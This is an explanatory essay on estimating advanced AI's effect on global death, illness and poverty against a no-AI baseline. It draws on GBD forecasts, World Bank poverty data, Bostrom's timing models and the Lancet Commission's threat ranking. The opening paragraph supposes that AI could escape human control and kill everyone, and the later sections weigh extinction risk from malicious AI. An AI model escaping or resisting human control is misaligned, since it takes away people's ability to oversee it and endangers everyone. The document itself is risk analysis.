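# How advanced AI could change human welfare and death rates, compared with a world without it

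## The comparison and its units

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including scientific research. It could speed up the discovery of treatments, make goods cheaper and help poor countries grow. It could also put people out of work, help someone build a biological weapon, or escape human control and kill everyone. Researchers in public health, economics, forecasting and philosophy have each tried to estimate some of these effects, usually in different units and against different points of comparison. They are all asking how deaths and welfare with advanced AI would differ from what would happen without it.

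### Baseline and added risk

The baseline is what would happen to deaths, health and income if nobody developed advanced AI. Medicine would still improve and populations would still age. About 62 million people died in 2024, or 170,000 a day, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which draws on United Nations estimates. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, expect ageing alone to keep pushing yearly deaths up in the coming decades. So a rise in deaths after advanced AI arrives would not by itself show that AI was harmful, nor would a fall in child mortality that was already under way show that it was beneficial.

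Epidemiologists routinely make this kind of subtraction. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), an international effort to measure health loss, does it for smoking, air pollution and other risks. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) estimates how much illness would have occurred if exposure had been at its least harmful level, and attributes the rest to the risk. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* compares deaths in 2020 and 2021 with the number researchers would have expected without the COVID-19 pandemic. In both cases, researchers can observe one of the two worlds. With advanced AI, they have to estimate both the future that includes it and the future that lacks it, and an error in either estimate affects the calculated difference.

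Added risk is the probability of a harm with advanced AI minus its probability in the baseline. As an invented example, suppose that without advanced AI the chance of a war or pandemic ending humanity this century is 2%. Suppose also that AI-assisted defences would cut this to 1.5%, but that AI would bring a 3% danger of its own. The total with AI is then roughly 4.5%, and the added risk is 2.5 percentage points rather than 3. If AI's own danger were only 0.3%, the total would be 1.8% and the added risk would be negative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the world without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is not safe either, so the choice is between two risky paths. That is correct, but it doesn't establish which path is riskier.

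### Three comparisons that people confuse

"With AI or without it" can mean at least three things.

One comparison is between a world with advanced AI and a world that never develops it. It includes all the cures and income that AI would bring, and all the harm.

Another comparison is between advanced AI now and advanced AI later. Both worlds get the benefits eventually, so most of them cancel out. The remaining differences are the benefits people would miss during the wait and any effect the wait has on the risk. A person can consistently believe that advanced AI is much better than none and that delaying it by ten years would be better still.

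The last comparison is between advanced AI with safeguards and advanced AI without them. Most of the benefits again cancel, so the result depends on how much money or time the safeguards take and how much harm they prevent.

People often use evidence for one comparison to support another. A large estimate of the lives AI medicine could save is directly relevant to whether to have AI at all, but for a two-year delay, only the lives it would save in those two years count. Bostrom separates these questions by first comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and only then varying the date. The same problem arises with safety tests. In an earlier version of his model, the decision-maker knows how risky the system is at the start, which isn't true in the version with tests, so comparing the two directly would mix up the value of testing with the value of knowing the risk. Bostrom instead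 compares testing with no testing from the same initial uncertainty, and finds that tests improve the expected outcome, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

### What the units measure

Deaths are the simplest unit and the easiest to check. But a death count treats a newborn's death the same as a 95-year-old's and leaves out illness that doesn't kill. Also, because everyone dies eventually, a count of "deaths prevented" only has meaning within a specified period. A drug that delays a death from 2035 to 2060 prevents one death if the period is the 2030s, but none if it is the whole century.

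Life-years address this by weighting each death by the years the person would otherwise have lived. The result depends on the life table, which lists the expected remaining years at each age. The GBD's table, which *Covid-19 related excess mortality* reproduces, gives a 15-year-old 74 more years and a 65-year-old 25.7, so the younger person's death counts for nearly three times as much. Life-years still don't account for health, so a year in severe pain counts as a full year.

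The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, also counts illness. WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. For early death, analysts multiply the number of deaths at each age by the remaining years in the life table. For illness, they multiply the time people spend in a condition by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead), then add the two results. Someone who lives ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 and then dies 30 years early has lost (10 × 0.2) + 30 = 32 DALYs. Global estimates use one standard life table for every country, so a death at a given age counts equally in Chad and in Japan.

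The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, counts health gained, whereas the DALY counts health lost. One QALY is one year in full health. A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology research, gives the example of an imaginary patient who has three years to live at a quality of 0.61, or 1.83 QALYs. A treatment gives her five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs. The gain of 3.02 QALYs comes partly from better years and partly from more of them. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two measures also differ in their inputs. QALYs typically take their weights from the local population's preferences and expected lifespan from local survival data, while DALYs use universal weights. POST reports that some researchers also object that QALYs can disadvantage older and disabled people and may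 not fully capture mental health or wider social benefits. The conventional QALY scale stops at full health, so it cannot measure the full benefit if advanced AI made life twice as good as a healthy life today. Models that assume such a life use the word QALY in a looser sense.

Income per person and the number of people in extreme poverty (below the World Bank's international poverty line, adjusted for prices) measure what people can buy. Average income can rise while most people gain nothing. A poverty count does not change when a family moves from far below the line to just below it, or from just above it to comfort. In life satisfaction surveys, people rate how their lives are going, which covers friendship, work and freedom as well as money and health. However, the rating scale has a maximum, and people get used to changes in their lives. POST lists one attempt to combine life satisfaction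 with health, the wellbeing year (WELLBY).

These averages are useless for measuring a catastrophe because they exclude the people it kills. If an event killed a tenth of the people in every income group and survivors' incomes didn't change, average income would stay the same and the number of poor people would fall by a tenth.

### From a yearly risk to a cumulative one

The mortality hazard is the chance that a living person dies within the next year. Adding up yearly hazards gives too high a total, because nobody can die twice. The right method is to multiply the chances of surviving each year and subtract the result from 1. With a constant hazard h, the chance of dying within n years is

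1 − (1 − h)^n.

Bostrom assumes 40 remaining years of life on average, which corresponds to a constant hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The chance of dying within ten years is then 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%, while adding the yearly risks would give 25%. Over 40 years the chance is about 64%, while addition would give 100%. The same formula works for a yearly risk of catastrophe.

A constant hazard is convenient but describes human mortality poorly. Ritchie and Mathieu give 63 million deaths in 2025 among about 8.2 billion people, a rate of 0.77%, which is less than a third of the flat 2.5%. Real hazards are low for most of life and climb steeply in old age, so a flat hazard with the same average lifespan moves many deaths forward into the next few years. A model built on the flat rate will therefore tend to overstate how many people die during a short delay. A weakness of the population-wide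 rate, noted in Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024), is that if two countries have the same mortality at every age, the one with more old people will have the higher rate.

### What a 1% chance of extinction amounts to

To find expected deaths, multiply the number of deaths in each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives a UN projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026. If there is a 1% chance that all of them die, and otherwise nothing happens, then:

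- 1% of 8.3 billion is 83 million expected deaths.
- At 170,000 ordinary deaths a day, that equals 488 days, or about 16 months, of ordinary deaths.
- At 40 remaining years each, it is about 3.3 billion expected life-years.

The GBD collaborators estimate that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, with an uncertainty range of 2.57 to 3.08 billion. So a 1% chance of extinction is a larger expected loss of life-years than all the early death and illness of that year.

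The comparison is a little unfair because it counts fewer years lost per death for extinction than DALYs would. The 40 years is actual life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded. DALYs use a standard table with longer life expectancies. By interpolation, that table gives a 30-year-old nearly 60 more years, and using 60 instead of 40 would bring the loss from 83 million deaths to close to 5 billion years. The DALY total also includes years of illness, which the extinction figure leaves out.

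These numbers all describe the same risk, but they feel different. A 99% chance that nothing happens sounds reassuring, while 83 million expected deaths is more than the number of people who die worldwide in a normal year. Spread over everyone alive, the loss is 1% of 40 years, or just under five months of life per person, which many people would accept in exchange for a good enough treatment.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can also change the conclusion. Suppose that waiting five years would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, preventing 83 million expected deaths. About 310 million people die in five ordinary years. Counting only deaths, waiting is worse if AI would have prevented more than 27% of those deaths. But most ordinary deaths come late in life. If preventing an ordinary death added 15 years of life, while each death by extinction took away 40, waiting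 would be worse only if AI would have prevented more than about 71% of the ordinary deaths. These figures are invented too, and both totals would change if people lived far longer after AI. Still, someone who thought AI would prevent half of ordinary deaths would favor waiting if they counted years of life, but not if they counted deaths.

### What averages and expected values hide

Suppose AI medicine would add half a year to everyone's life but carry a 1% chance of extinction. Subtracting the roughly five months just calculated from that half year leaves an average gain of about five weeks. A person with five years left gains over five months, because they have few years to lose. A person with 60 years left loses more than five weeks. Bostrom likewise observes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are young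 and comfortable. These figures assume that everyone gets the medicine. If it reached only rich countries, people elsewhere would bear the risk without the benefit, and the global average could still be positive.

Expected deaths also don't show whether humanity would survive. Bostrom notes that one could read the risk of doom as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 1% chance that everyone dies equals a certainty that 1% of people die, since both come to 83 million expected deaths. But if 1% of people are certain to die, 8.2 billion survive and go on having children. If there is a 1% chance that everyone dies, the most likely number of deaths is zero, but the worst outcome has no survivors. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will think the 1% risk of extinction much worse than the certain loss.

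Even for people alive today, two prospects with the same expected life-years need not be equal in value. The standard QALY method assumes risk neutrality, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with a person who is indifferent between one extra year for certain and an even chance of two years or none. Bostrom concedes that hardly anyone would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and adjusts some of the later models to reflect this. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom doubts that the adjustment goes nearly far enough. Haggstrom argues that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that nobody should impose such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Haggstrom offers no survey to support the claim about preferences, and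 people do accept risky operations. But patients consent to those operations first, and an estimate of expected life-years is no substitute for consent.

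## Deaths, illness and poverty without advanced AI

Current totals for deaths, illness and poverty are fairly reliable. Projections are less reliable because they depend on which past period the forecaster extrapolates from, and because they already include technical progress that people may later credit to AI.

### Who dies, and of what

*Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) estimates 60.1 million deaths in 2023, with a range of 59.0 to 61.1 million. This is slightly fewer than the UN's 62 million for 2024. Part of the difference is that the UN figure is for a year later, and yearly deaths are rising by up to a million. The rest comes from differences in method. Many countries have no complete register of deaths, so researchers fill the gaps with surveys, censuses and verbal autopsies, in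 which interviewers ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms.

*Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from the UN's inter-agency group (UN IGME), gives 4.9 million deaths before the age of five in 2024. The GBD figure for 2023 is about 5% lower, at 4.67 million. The difference in years doesn't explain this gap, because child deaths are falling and the 2023 figure should be the higher one. An effect of AI smaller than the gap would be hard to detect in the global total.

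UN IGME counts another 2.1 million deaths among older children and young people, bringing the total under age 25 to 7 million, or about 11% of all deaths. According to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026), 54% of these deaths were in sub-Saharan Africa, up from 38% in 2000, and 25% were in Southern Asia, down from 37%. Newborns accounted for 2.3 million of the deaths before age five. According to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), proven, low-cost measures could prevent most under-five deaths.

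Stroke and heart disease caused by narrowed arteries kill the most people across all ages, as they did before the pandemic. COVID-19 was the leading cause of death in 2021 but had dropped to 20th by 2023, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025). Disorders of newborns cause the most years of life lost. The average age at death rose from 46.8 in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023. For women, it is 80.9 in high-income countries and 38.0 in sub-Saharan Africa.

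That last figure is low partly because children die more often in Africa, but also because African populations are young and so have few old people. Life expectancy gives a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the age mix. *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute INED bases on UN projections, gives 64.4 years for Africa, 75.4 for Asia, 76.2 for Latin America and the Caribbean, 79.6 for Europe and 80.1 for Northern America, compared with 73.8 for the world. Differences between individual countries are much larger. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (GBD 2021 Forecasting Collaborators, 2024) gives a 2022 life expectancy of 88.1 years for women in Japan and 49.2 for men in the Central African Republic.

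### Illness and suffering

*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* reports that non-communicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes accounted for 1.80 billion of the 2.80 billion DALYs lost in 2023. Infections, malnutrition and the conditions of pregnancy and birth accounted for 681 million, and injuries for most of the remaining 0.3 billion. The total burden has fallen by 12.6% since 2010, adjusted for population growth and ageing. Over the same period, the adjusted rate rose by 26% for depression and 63% for anxiety, though the estimate for anxiety is uncertain, ranging from 34% to 108%.

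In 2022, 33.8% of the total came from living with illness rather than dying early. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share was 20.1%.

This kind of suffering can be compared between countries by subtracting healthy life expectancy from life expectancy. Healthy life expectancy counts a year in poor health as only part of a year, so the gap is the amount of health a person can expect to lose while alive. For women in 2022, the gap was 11.5 years worldwide, 14.4 in the United States, 12.6 in Japan, 9.1 in Chad and 8.4 in Lesotho. It is smaller in Chad than in the United States because more women die before the ages at which chronic illness accumulates, not because they are healthier. The measure also misses grief, fear and loneliness unless they amount to a diagnosable illness. But it shows that longer lives have so far come with more years of illness, and a technology that only postponed death would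 widen the gap.

Much of the burden has known causes. The GBD study attributes 1.27 billion of the 2.80 billion DALYs to 88 risks that researchers can already measure, with high blood pressure responsible for 8.4% of the total. Drugs for blood pressure have existed for decades. Where the obstacle is a lack of money or clinics, or people's habits, faster scientific discovery would help less than the size of the burden suggests.

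### People in extreme poverty

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day in 2026. This is a "nowcast", meaning that economists projected the latest household surveys forward using estimates of economic growth. The most recent year with enough survey data is 2024, for which the World Bank (2026) gives 824 million in its September update. The United Nations' *No poverty* gives a higher figure for 2026, 826 million, most likely because the UN used older World Bank data. In September the bank lowered its count for 2024 by 22.5 million, mainly because a new survey replaced an extrapolation for South Asia.

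More than half of the extreme poor live in nine economies, and 71% live in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN. Another 2.9 billion people live above the extreme poverty line but on less than $8.30 a day. According to the World Bank, a single shock could push most people below $8.30 a day back into poverty.

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, according to *Extreme poverty falling steadily* (2025), an Our World in Data article published by bne IntelliNews. The change followed new data on prices and new national poverty lines, and the bank also revised the survey data. These revisions raised the count for 2022 from 713 million to 838 million without making anyone poorer, according to bank figures in HumanProgress' *Global extreme poverty rate fell from 2022 to 2025*. The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) objects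 that an expert commission had advised the bank to leave the line alone until 2030. It puts the increase at 200 million, well above the 125 million that the bank's figures for 2022 imply. Anyone estimating AI's effects who compares a pre-2025 projection with a count from 2026 could find a rise in poverty that didn't happen.

### How forecasters project deaths to 2050

The GBD forecasters project deaths and illness for 204 countries and territories. In outline, their calculation goes like this:

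1. They project income per person, schooling and fertility in each country and combine the three into one number, the Socio-demographic Index (SDI).
2. They project exposure to 68 risks, such as smoking, by combining twelve models. Six extend past rates of change and six tie exposure to the SDI.
3. For each of 220 causes of death, they fit an equation to past death rates and use it to project future ones.
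4. They extend the part of total mortality that the equation leaves unexplained, letting its drift fade over time. They then scale the separate causes so that they add up to the total.
5. They combine death rates with projected births and migration to get the population at each age, and multiply the rates by that population to get deaths.
6. For illness, they project how many people will have each condition, then convert these numbers and the projected deaths into DALYs.
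7. They run everything 500 times with slightly different inputs, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

The equation in step 3 is, with the subscripts removed,

ln(m) = α + β × SDI + θ × t + ln(S) + ε.

Here m is the death rate from one cause in one place, age group and sex, and α is the starting level. The term β × SDI captures the effect of development, and S captures changes in known risks such as smoking or blood pressure. The time term, θ × t, changes the death rate by a fixed percentage each year even if a country's income and habits stay the same. ε is the remainder.

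An invented example shows how much the time term can matter. Suppose 1,000 in every 100,000 people aged 70 die of heart disease each year. Over 28 years, suppose the time term lowers that rate by 1% a year, development lowers it by 0.5% a year, and reduced risks lower it by another 10% in total. The rate in 2050 is then 1,000 × e^(−0.28) × e^(−0.14) × 0.9, or about 591. Without the time term it would be 782, so 191 of the 409 deaths avoided come from a term whose only input is the passage of time. That term includes the effects of better drugs, better surgery and any other improvements that the measures of development and risk don't capture.

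The forecasters tested their method by using earlier data to predict 2010–19 and comparing its errors with those of a forecast that assumed nothing changed after 2009. Their method did better for deaths overall and for each of the three broad groups of causes, but worse for some narrower groups, including deaths from mental disorders. A no-change forecast is a weak benchmark, and ten years is a short test for a forecast that runs for 28. The forecasters say their data didn't cover enough years to test the method over longer periods.

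### More deaths at a lower risk

The main results, for the future that the forecasters consider most likely, are these:

| | 2022 | 2050 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 60.1 million | 90.7 million | +51% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 756 | 967 | +28% |
| Deaths per 100,000, age-standardised | 736 | 548 | −26% |
| DALYs | 2.67 billion | 3.15 billion | +18% |
| Share of DALYs from living with illness | 33.8% | 41.1% | +7.3 points |
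| Life expectancy at birth | 73.6 years | 78.2 years | +4.6 years |

The DALY total for 2022 is lower than the 2.80 billion for 2023 mainly because the two figures come from different rounds of the study. Researchers re-estimate the whole series in each round, so totals for different years are safely comparable only when they come from the same round.

Deaths rise by half while the age-standardised rate, which holds the age mix constant, falls by a quarter. These can both happen when a population ages. For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 people are young, with a 0.4% yearly risk of dying, and 100 are old, with a 4% risk. On average, 3.6 young and 4 old people die each year, or 7.6 in all. If the risks fall to 0.3% and 3.5% but the number of old people rises to 200 of the 1,000, average deaths become 2.4 plus 7, or 9.4. That is almost a quarter more deaths, even though the risk has fallen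 in both age groups.

The GBD forecast can be roughly split into the effects of population growth, ageing and lower risk at each age. Dividing deaths by the death rate gives a population of 7.9 billion in 2022 and 9.4 billion in 2050, so population growth alone would raise deaths by 18%. Ageing would raise them by a further 72%, and the lower risk at each age cuts them by 26%, so deaths rise by about 50% overall (1.18 × 1.72 × 0.74 ≈ 1.5). If risk at each age didn't fall, about 122 million people would die in 2050 instead of 91 million, so the baseline already includes about 31 million fewer deaths that year. These figures are approximate because the age-standardised rate gives each age group a fixed weight that doesn't match the population of 2050.

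Between 1950 and 2023, yearly deaths rose by 35% while the age-standardised death rate fell by two-thirds. In *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health*, Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues (2025) analysed UN data for the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health. They find that falling risks of death at each age pulled the overall death rate down to its lowest point in 2019, and they expect ageing to push it up strongly from now on. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at 80 or older, compared with 17% in 1995. StatisticsTimes, using UN figures, puts the year when deaths overtake births at 2084. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports the UN's estimate of an 80% chance that world population will peak within this century.

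Progress is also slowing. Life expectancy grew by 0.27 years per calendar year between 1990 and 2019, and the GBD forecasters expect it to grow by 0.16 years per calendar year from 2022 to 2050. Chang and colleagues find that the fall in death rates among people aged 50 to 69 slowed in the 2010s everywhere except sub-Saharan Africa. In the United States, death rates among people aged 15 to 69 rose. Diabetes is the main disease that became deadlier at a given age, in every region.

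The gap in life expectancy between regions should still narrow. The GBD forecast has life expectancy rising from 64.4 to 73.6 years in sub-Saharan Africa by 2050, and from 81.4 to 83.3 in high-income countries. Healthy life expectancy would rise more slowly, with women worldwide gaining about 4.2 years of life but only 2.8 years of healthy life.

Illness and early death could fall without any new technology. The GBD forecasters ran a scenario in which unsafe water, smoking, poor diet, high blood pressure, childhood malnutrition and several other risks disappear by 2050, and vaccination for common childhood diseases reaches everyone. In that scenario, DALYs in 2050 are 15.4% lower than in the main forecast. *Global Health 2050* gives a more optimistic estimate for early deaths. The GBD researchers on causes of death summarise it as finding that targeted investment could cut the chance of dying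 before 70 by as much as half by mid-century. The results are compatible because the first covers illness and death at all ages, while the second covers only deaths before 70. Both leave a large burden among older people, which new treatments would have to reduce.

### What slower growth and aid cuts would do

The World Bank expects both the number and the share of people in extreme poverty to be higher in 2030 than today if economies keep growing as they did in the 2010s. The United Nations is a little more optimistic, projecting that about 9% of humanity will still be poor in 2030, but its figure doesn't account for the recent crisis in the Middle East.

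*Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026), a World Bank data story, projects that the world's extreme poverty rate will rise from about 10% today to about 15% in 2050 if current trends continue, adding more than 600 million people. In countries where over a tenth of people are extremely poor, the population grows by nearly 2.5% a year, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. The world's poverty rate can therefore rise even if the rate falls in every country, because a growing share of people live in the poorer ones. Over half of the extreme poor now live in countries where poverty has increased over the past decade.

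If every country could match South Korea's historical pace of growth, the extreme poverty rate would fall to 1.2% by 2050, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. The difference between 1.2% and 15% is about 1.3 billion people, and it comes entirely from which growth record is extended. Growth alone may not be enough. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, global consumption has risen by 70% since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement.

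The GBD's health forecast and Mahler's poverty forecast can't simply be combined into a baseline, because they imply different paths for incomes in sub-Saharan Africa. The health forecast gives the region nine more years of life expectancy partly because it includes expected gains in income and schooling. If incomes stagnate, as Mahler's projection implies, the health gains are probably too optimistic.

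Child mortality shows how much a baseline forecast depends on recent trends. UNICEF reports that the under-five death rate fell by 3.9% a year before a slowdown that began around 2015, and has fallen by 1.5% a year since. If the faster pace had lasted until 2024, about a million fewer young children would have died that year. A forecast that extended the 2000–2015 trend would therefore have underestimated deaths in 2024 by about a million.

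Cuts in foreign aid could slow the decline further. According to the United Nations, aid grants for reducing poverty fell by 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, to $19.1 billion, and the largest cut, $1.5 billion, was to basic health care. The GBD researchers warned in late 2025 that major cuts in health aid could reverse the gains against infectious disease and deaths around birth, and that poor countries with a heavy disease burden would suffer most. The forecast to 2050 predates that warning and came with the caveat that continued progress depends on continued investment.

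If births stay constant and under-five deaths remain at 4.9 million a year until 2030, instead of continuing to fall by 1.5% a year, about 1.5 million more children would die over those six years. This estimate covers only young children and assumes that progress stalls but does not reverse. The number of deaths would be higher if clinics closed and death rates rose, or if adults with HIV lost their treatment.

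### Do these projections leave AI out?

The GBD forecasters say they left out advances in artificial intelligence because they had too little evidence of its effects. They left out malicious AI, nuclear escalation and bioterrorism for the same reason. Their health data end in 2021, before the current generation of AI systems. The forecast is therefore close to a baseline without AI, though not one without new technology, because the time term and, less directly, the projected growth in income extend the effect of past inventions to 2050.

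This makes it easy to count the same gain twice. Suppose a study finds that AI will produce a drug that cuts deaths from heart disease by 20%. Taking 20% off the GBD forecast is correct only if human researchers wouldn't have found the drug, or something equally good, by 2050. If they would have found it in 2045 and AI finds it in 2032, only the deaths it prevents in the 13 years between count as a gain from AI.

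Suppose someone predicts that by 2050 advanced AI will halve the risk of death at every age compared with 2022. On the rough breakdown above, about 61 million people would then die in 2050, about as many as die each year now. That is 61 million fewer than the 122 million who would die with no progress at all, but AI would account for only about 30 million of the difference, because the GBD forecast without advanced AI is already down to 91 million. Halving the GBD forecast instead would give 45 million deaths, but that would require a 63% fall in risk from 2022, more than the 50% predicted.

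The forecasters also erred in the opposite direction by leaving out the mass use of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, and of polypills, which combine several heart medicines in one tablet. Neither depends on advanced AI, so if they spread quickly and deaths fall below the forecast, it would be wrong to credit AI. Research might also have slowed without AI, because the easier discoveries have already been made. In that case the trend is too optimistic as a baseline, and AI would deserve credit for part of the progress that the forecasters assumed would happen anyway.

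The World Bank's poverty nowcasts for 2025 and 2026 rest on growth projections from June 2026, which presumably include any growth economists expected from AI investment. Adding an estimate of AI's effect on growth to these nowcasts would count some of that effect twice. This problem affects Mahler's projections less because they extend past performance.

A cleaner method is to run one model twice, changing only the assumption about AI. The GBD forecasters already do this with risk factors such as smoking. An AI scenario would need explicit assumptions about which treatments arrive earlier, by how many years, and in which countries. Unlike a list of cures, it would also account for the fact that people saved by a heart drug later die of something else. In the GBD scenario without smoking and high blood pressure, for example, deaths from Alzheimer's disease can rise among the very old as deaths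 from heart disease fall.

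## Rare catastrophes, and the Lancet Commission's comparison of AI with other threats

The GBD forecast leaves out nuclear escalation and bioterrorism. Death statistics for most years also leave out such catastrophes, because pandemics, world wars and nuclear wars are rare. But these events can kill so many people that a baseline without them is too optimistic. For example, an estimate based on average deaths in the 2010s would have put the toll of new pandemics close to zero, just before COVID-19.

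Counting expected deaths includes rare catastrophes in the baseline. A 0.1% chance each year of an event that kills a billion people adds a million expected deaths a year, but there is a 93% chance that the event won't happen in the next 75 years, so decades of death statistics would probably show no sign of the risk.

### What the records of pandemics and wars can support

The record of pandemics is long enough to give a usable rate. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which published a large comparison of threats in October 2026, used a database of 61 major epidemics since 1600. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *A mesterséges intelligenciától a néma gyilkosokig* (2026) reports that moderate epidemics became much less frequent from the 1950s, as antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance spread. The rate of the worst pandemics, those that would kill more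 than 3 million people in a population of today's size, did not fall.

An earlier Lancet commission, which produced *Global Health 2050*, estimated a 23% chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within ten years and a 48% chance within 25 (Joi 2024, *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*). It defined that scale as more than 25 million deaths. Both figures fit a constant risk of about 2.6% a year, which would make the chance 86% over 75 years. Multiplying 2.6% by 25 million gives 650,000 expected deaths a year, or about 1% of all deaths. This is a minimum, because the estimate only covers pandemics that kill more than 25 million people.

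The risk from war is harder to estimate because a few of the many recorded wars account for a large share of the deaths. Two world wars began between 1914 and 1939, and none has begun in the 81 years since 1945. If world wars started at a constant rate of two per century, a gap that long would have a 19% chance of occurring, so it could easily be luck. If the rate had halved after 1945, the chance would be 44%. The gap is therefore only a little more than twice as likely under the lower rate.

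### Why nuclear war needs another method

Researchers can't calculate a rate for nuclear war in this way, because no two nuclear powers have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other, but they can count near misses. The Commission found 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, which works out to about one close call every three years.

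The yearly risk of war also depends on the chance that a close call ends in war, which is hard to estimate from the record. Even if one in eight close calls led to war, there would have been a 6% chance of getting through all 21 safely. If the true figure is one in 100, the risk of war over 75 years is about 22%, and if it is one in 1,000, about 2.5%.

*When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a 2026 analysis, uses the documented close calls to model how long a civilisation survives under nuclear threat. It estimates a hazard of roughly 0.1% to 1% a year for a civilisation that keeps its weapons on high alert, which compounds to between 7% and 53% over 75 years. It also finds that the hazard seems to have dropped substantially since the Cold War, but that the period since then is too short to say much about the risk today.

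For nuclear war and AI, the Commission relied instead on the judgement of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts).

### How the Commission chose its 17 threats

Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, chaired the Commission with Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund. The list of topics in Murray's announcement, IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), included pandemics, climate change, conflict, shrinking workforces, obesity and antimicrobial resistance. The list didn't mention AI, but it left room for threats that might emerge. A later CSIS summary of an interview with Murray, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, describes malicious use of AI as a "wildcard" that the Commission had to take into account.

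The researchers looked at hundreds of diseases, risks and social conditions in 204 countries and territories. A threat counted as catastrophic if it met three conditions, which HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* lists:

- It could cost at least one billion DALYs by 2100.
- There were enough data to model it.
- Policy could make a real difference to it.

One billion DALYs is about twice the Commission's estimate of the DALYs lost to COVID-19. Accounts differ on which DALYs count towards the threshold. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Kanem as saying at the launch that each threat would cause a billion DALYs in the reference scenario, the Commission's main forecast. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) describes the threshold as a billion DALYs that the world could avoid. A threat that is large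 but hard to influence might meet the first definition but not the second.

The Commission put malicious AI and nuclear conflict followed by famine at the top of its list because they could cause human extinction this century. The other 15 threats are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of aid for health, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low education, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing.

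The Commission deliberately left ischaemic heart disease and some cancers off its list, even though they are leading causes of death, because, as Portfolio explains, they already get plenty of political attention and money. It also dropped asteroids and supervolcanoes, which it thought too unlikely to matter before 2100. Mirror life, meaning synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, has no entry of its own because nobody has made it yet and it is too early to quantify the danger. But Portfolio reports that the Commission mentions malicious production of mirror bacteria as one way AI could do harm.

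### What "amenable" DALYs measure

In the reference scenario, the world loses 246 billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, an average of about 3.3 billion a year. This is close to the GBD forecast of 3.15 billion for 2050. Life expectancy rises by 8.65 years over the period, but healthy life expectancy rises by only 5.69.

The figures for individual threats instead measure "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs, which World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* defines as the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat. The researchers based these scenarios on how countries have fared in the past.

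As an invented example, suppose smoking would cause 6 billion DALYs by 2100 if every country did as badly as the worst plausible case, and 2 billion if every country did as well as the best. The amenable burden is the difference, 4 billion. If the world is currently on course for 5 billion, better policy can prevent at most 3 billion. The other billion in the amenable burden would occur only if the world did worse than its current course. So the amenable burden differs from both the harm a threat is forecast to cause and the harm a new policy would prevent.

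The Commission's central estimates include these:

| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 | Equivalent in COVID-19 pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion | 46 |
| Low education | 16.1 billion | 32 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | 28 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | 21 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | 19 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 billion | 19 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.26 billion | 17 |
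| Conventional war | 7.71 billion | 15 |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 4 |
| Collapse of aid for health | 1.50 billion | 3 |

These rows shouldn't be added together. The Commission calculated each threat separately, and the same person can be obese, poor and badly educated.

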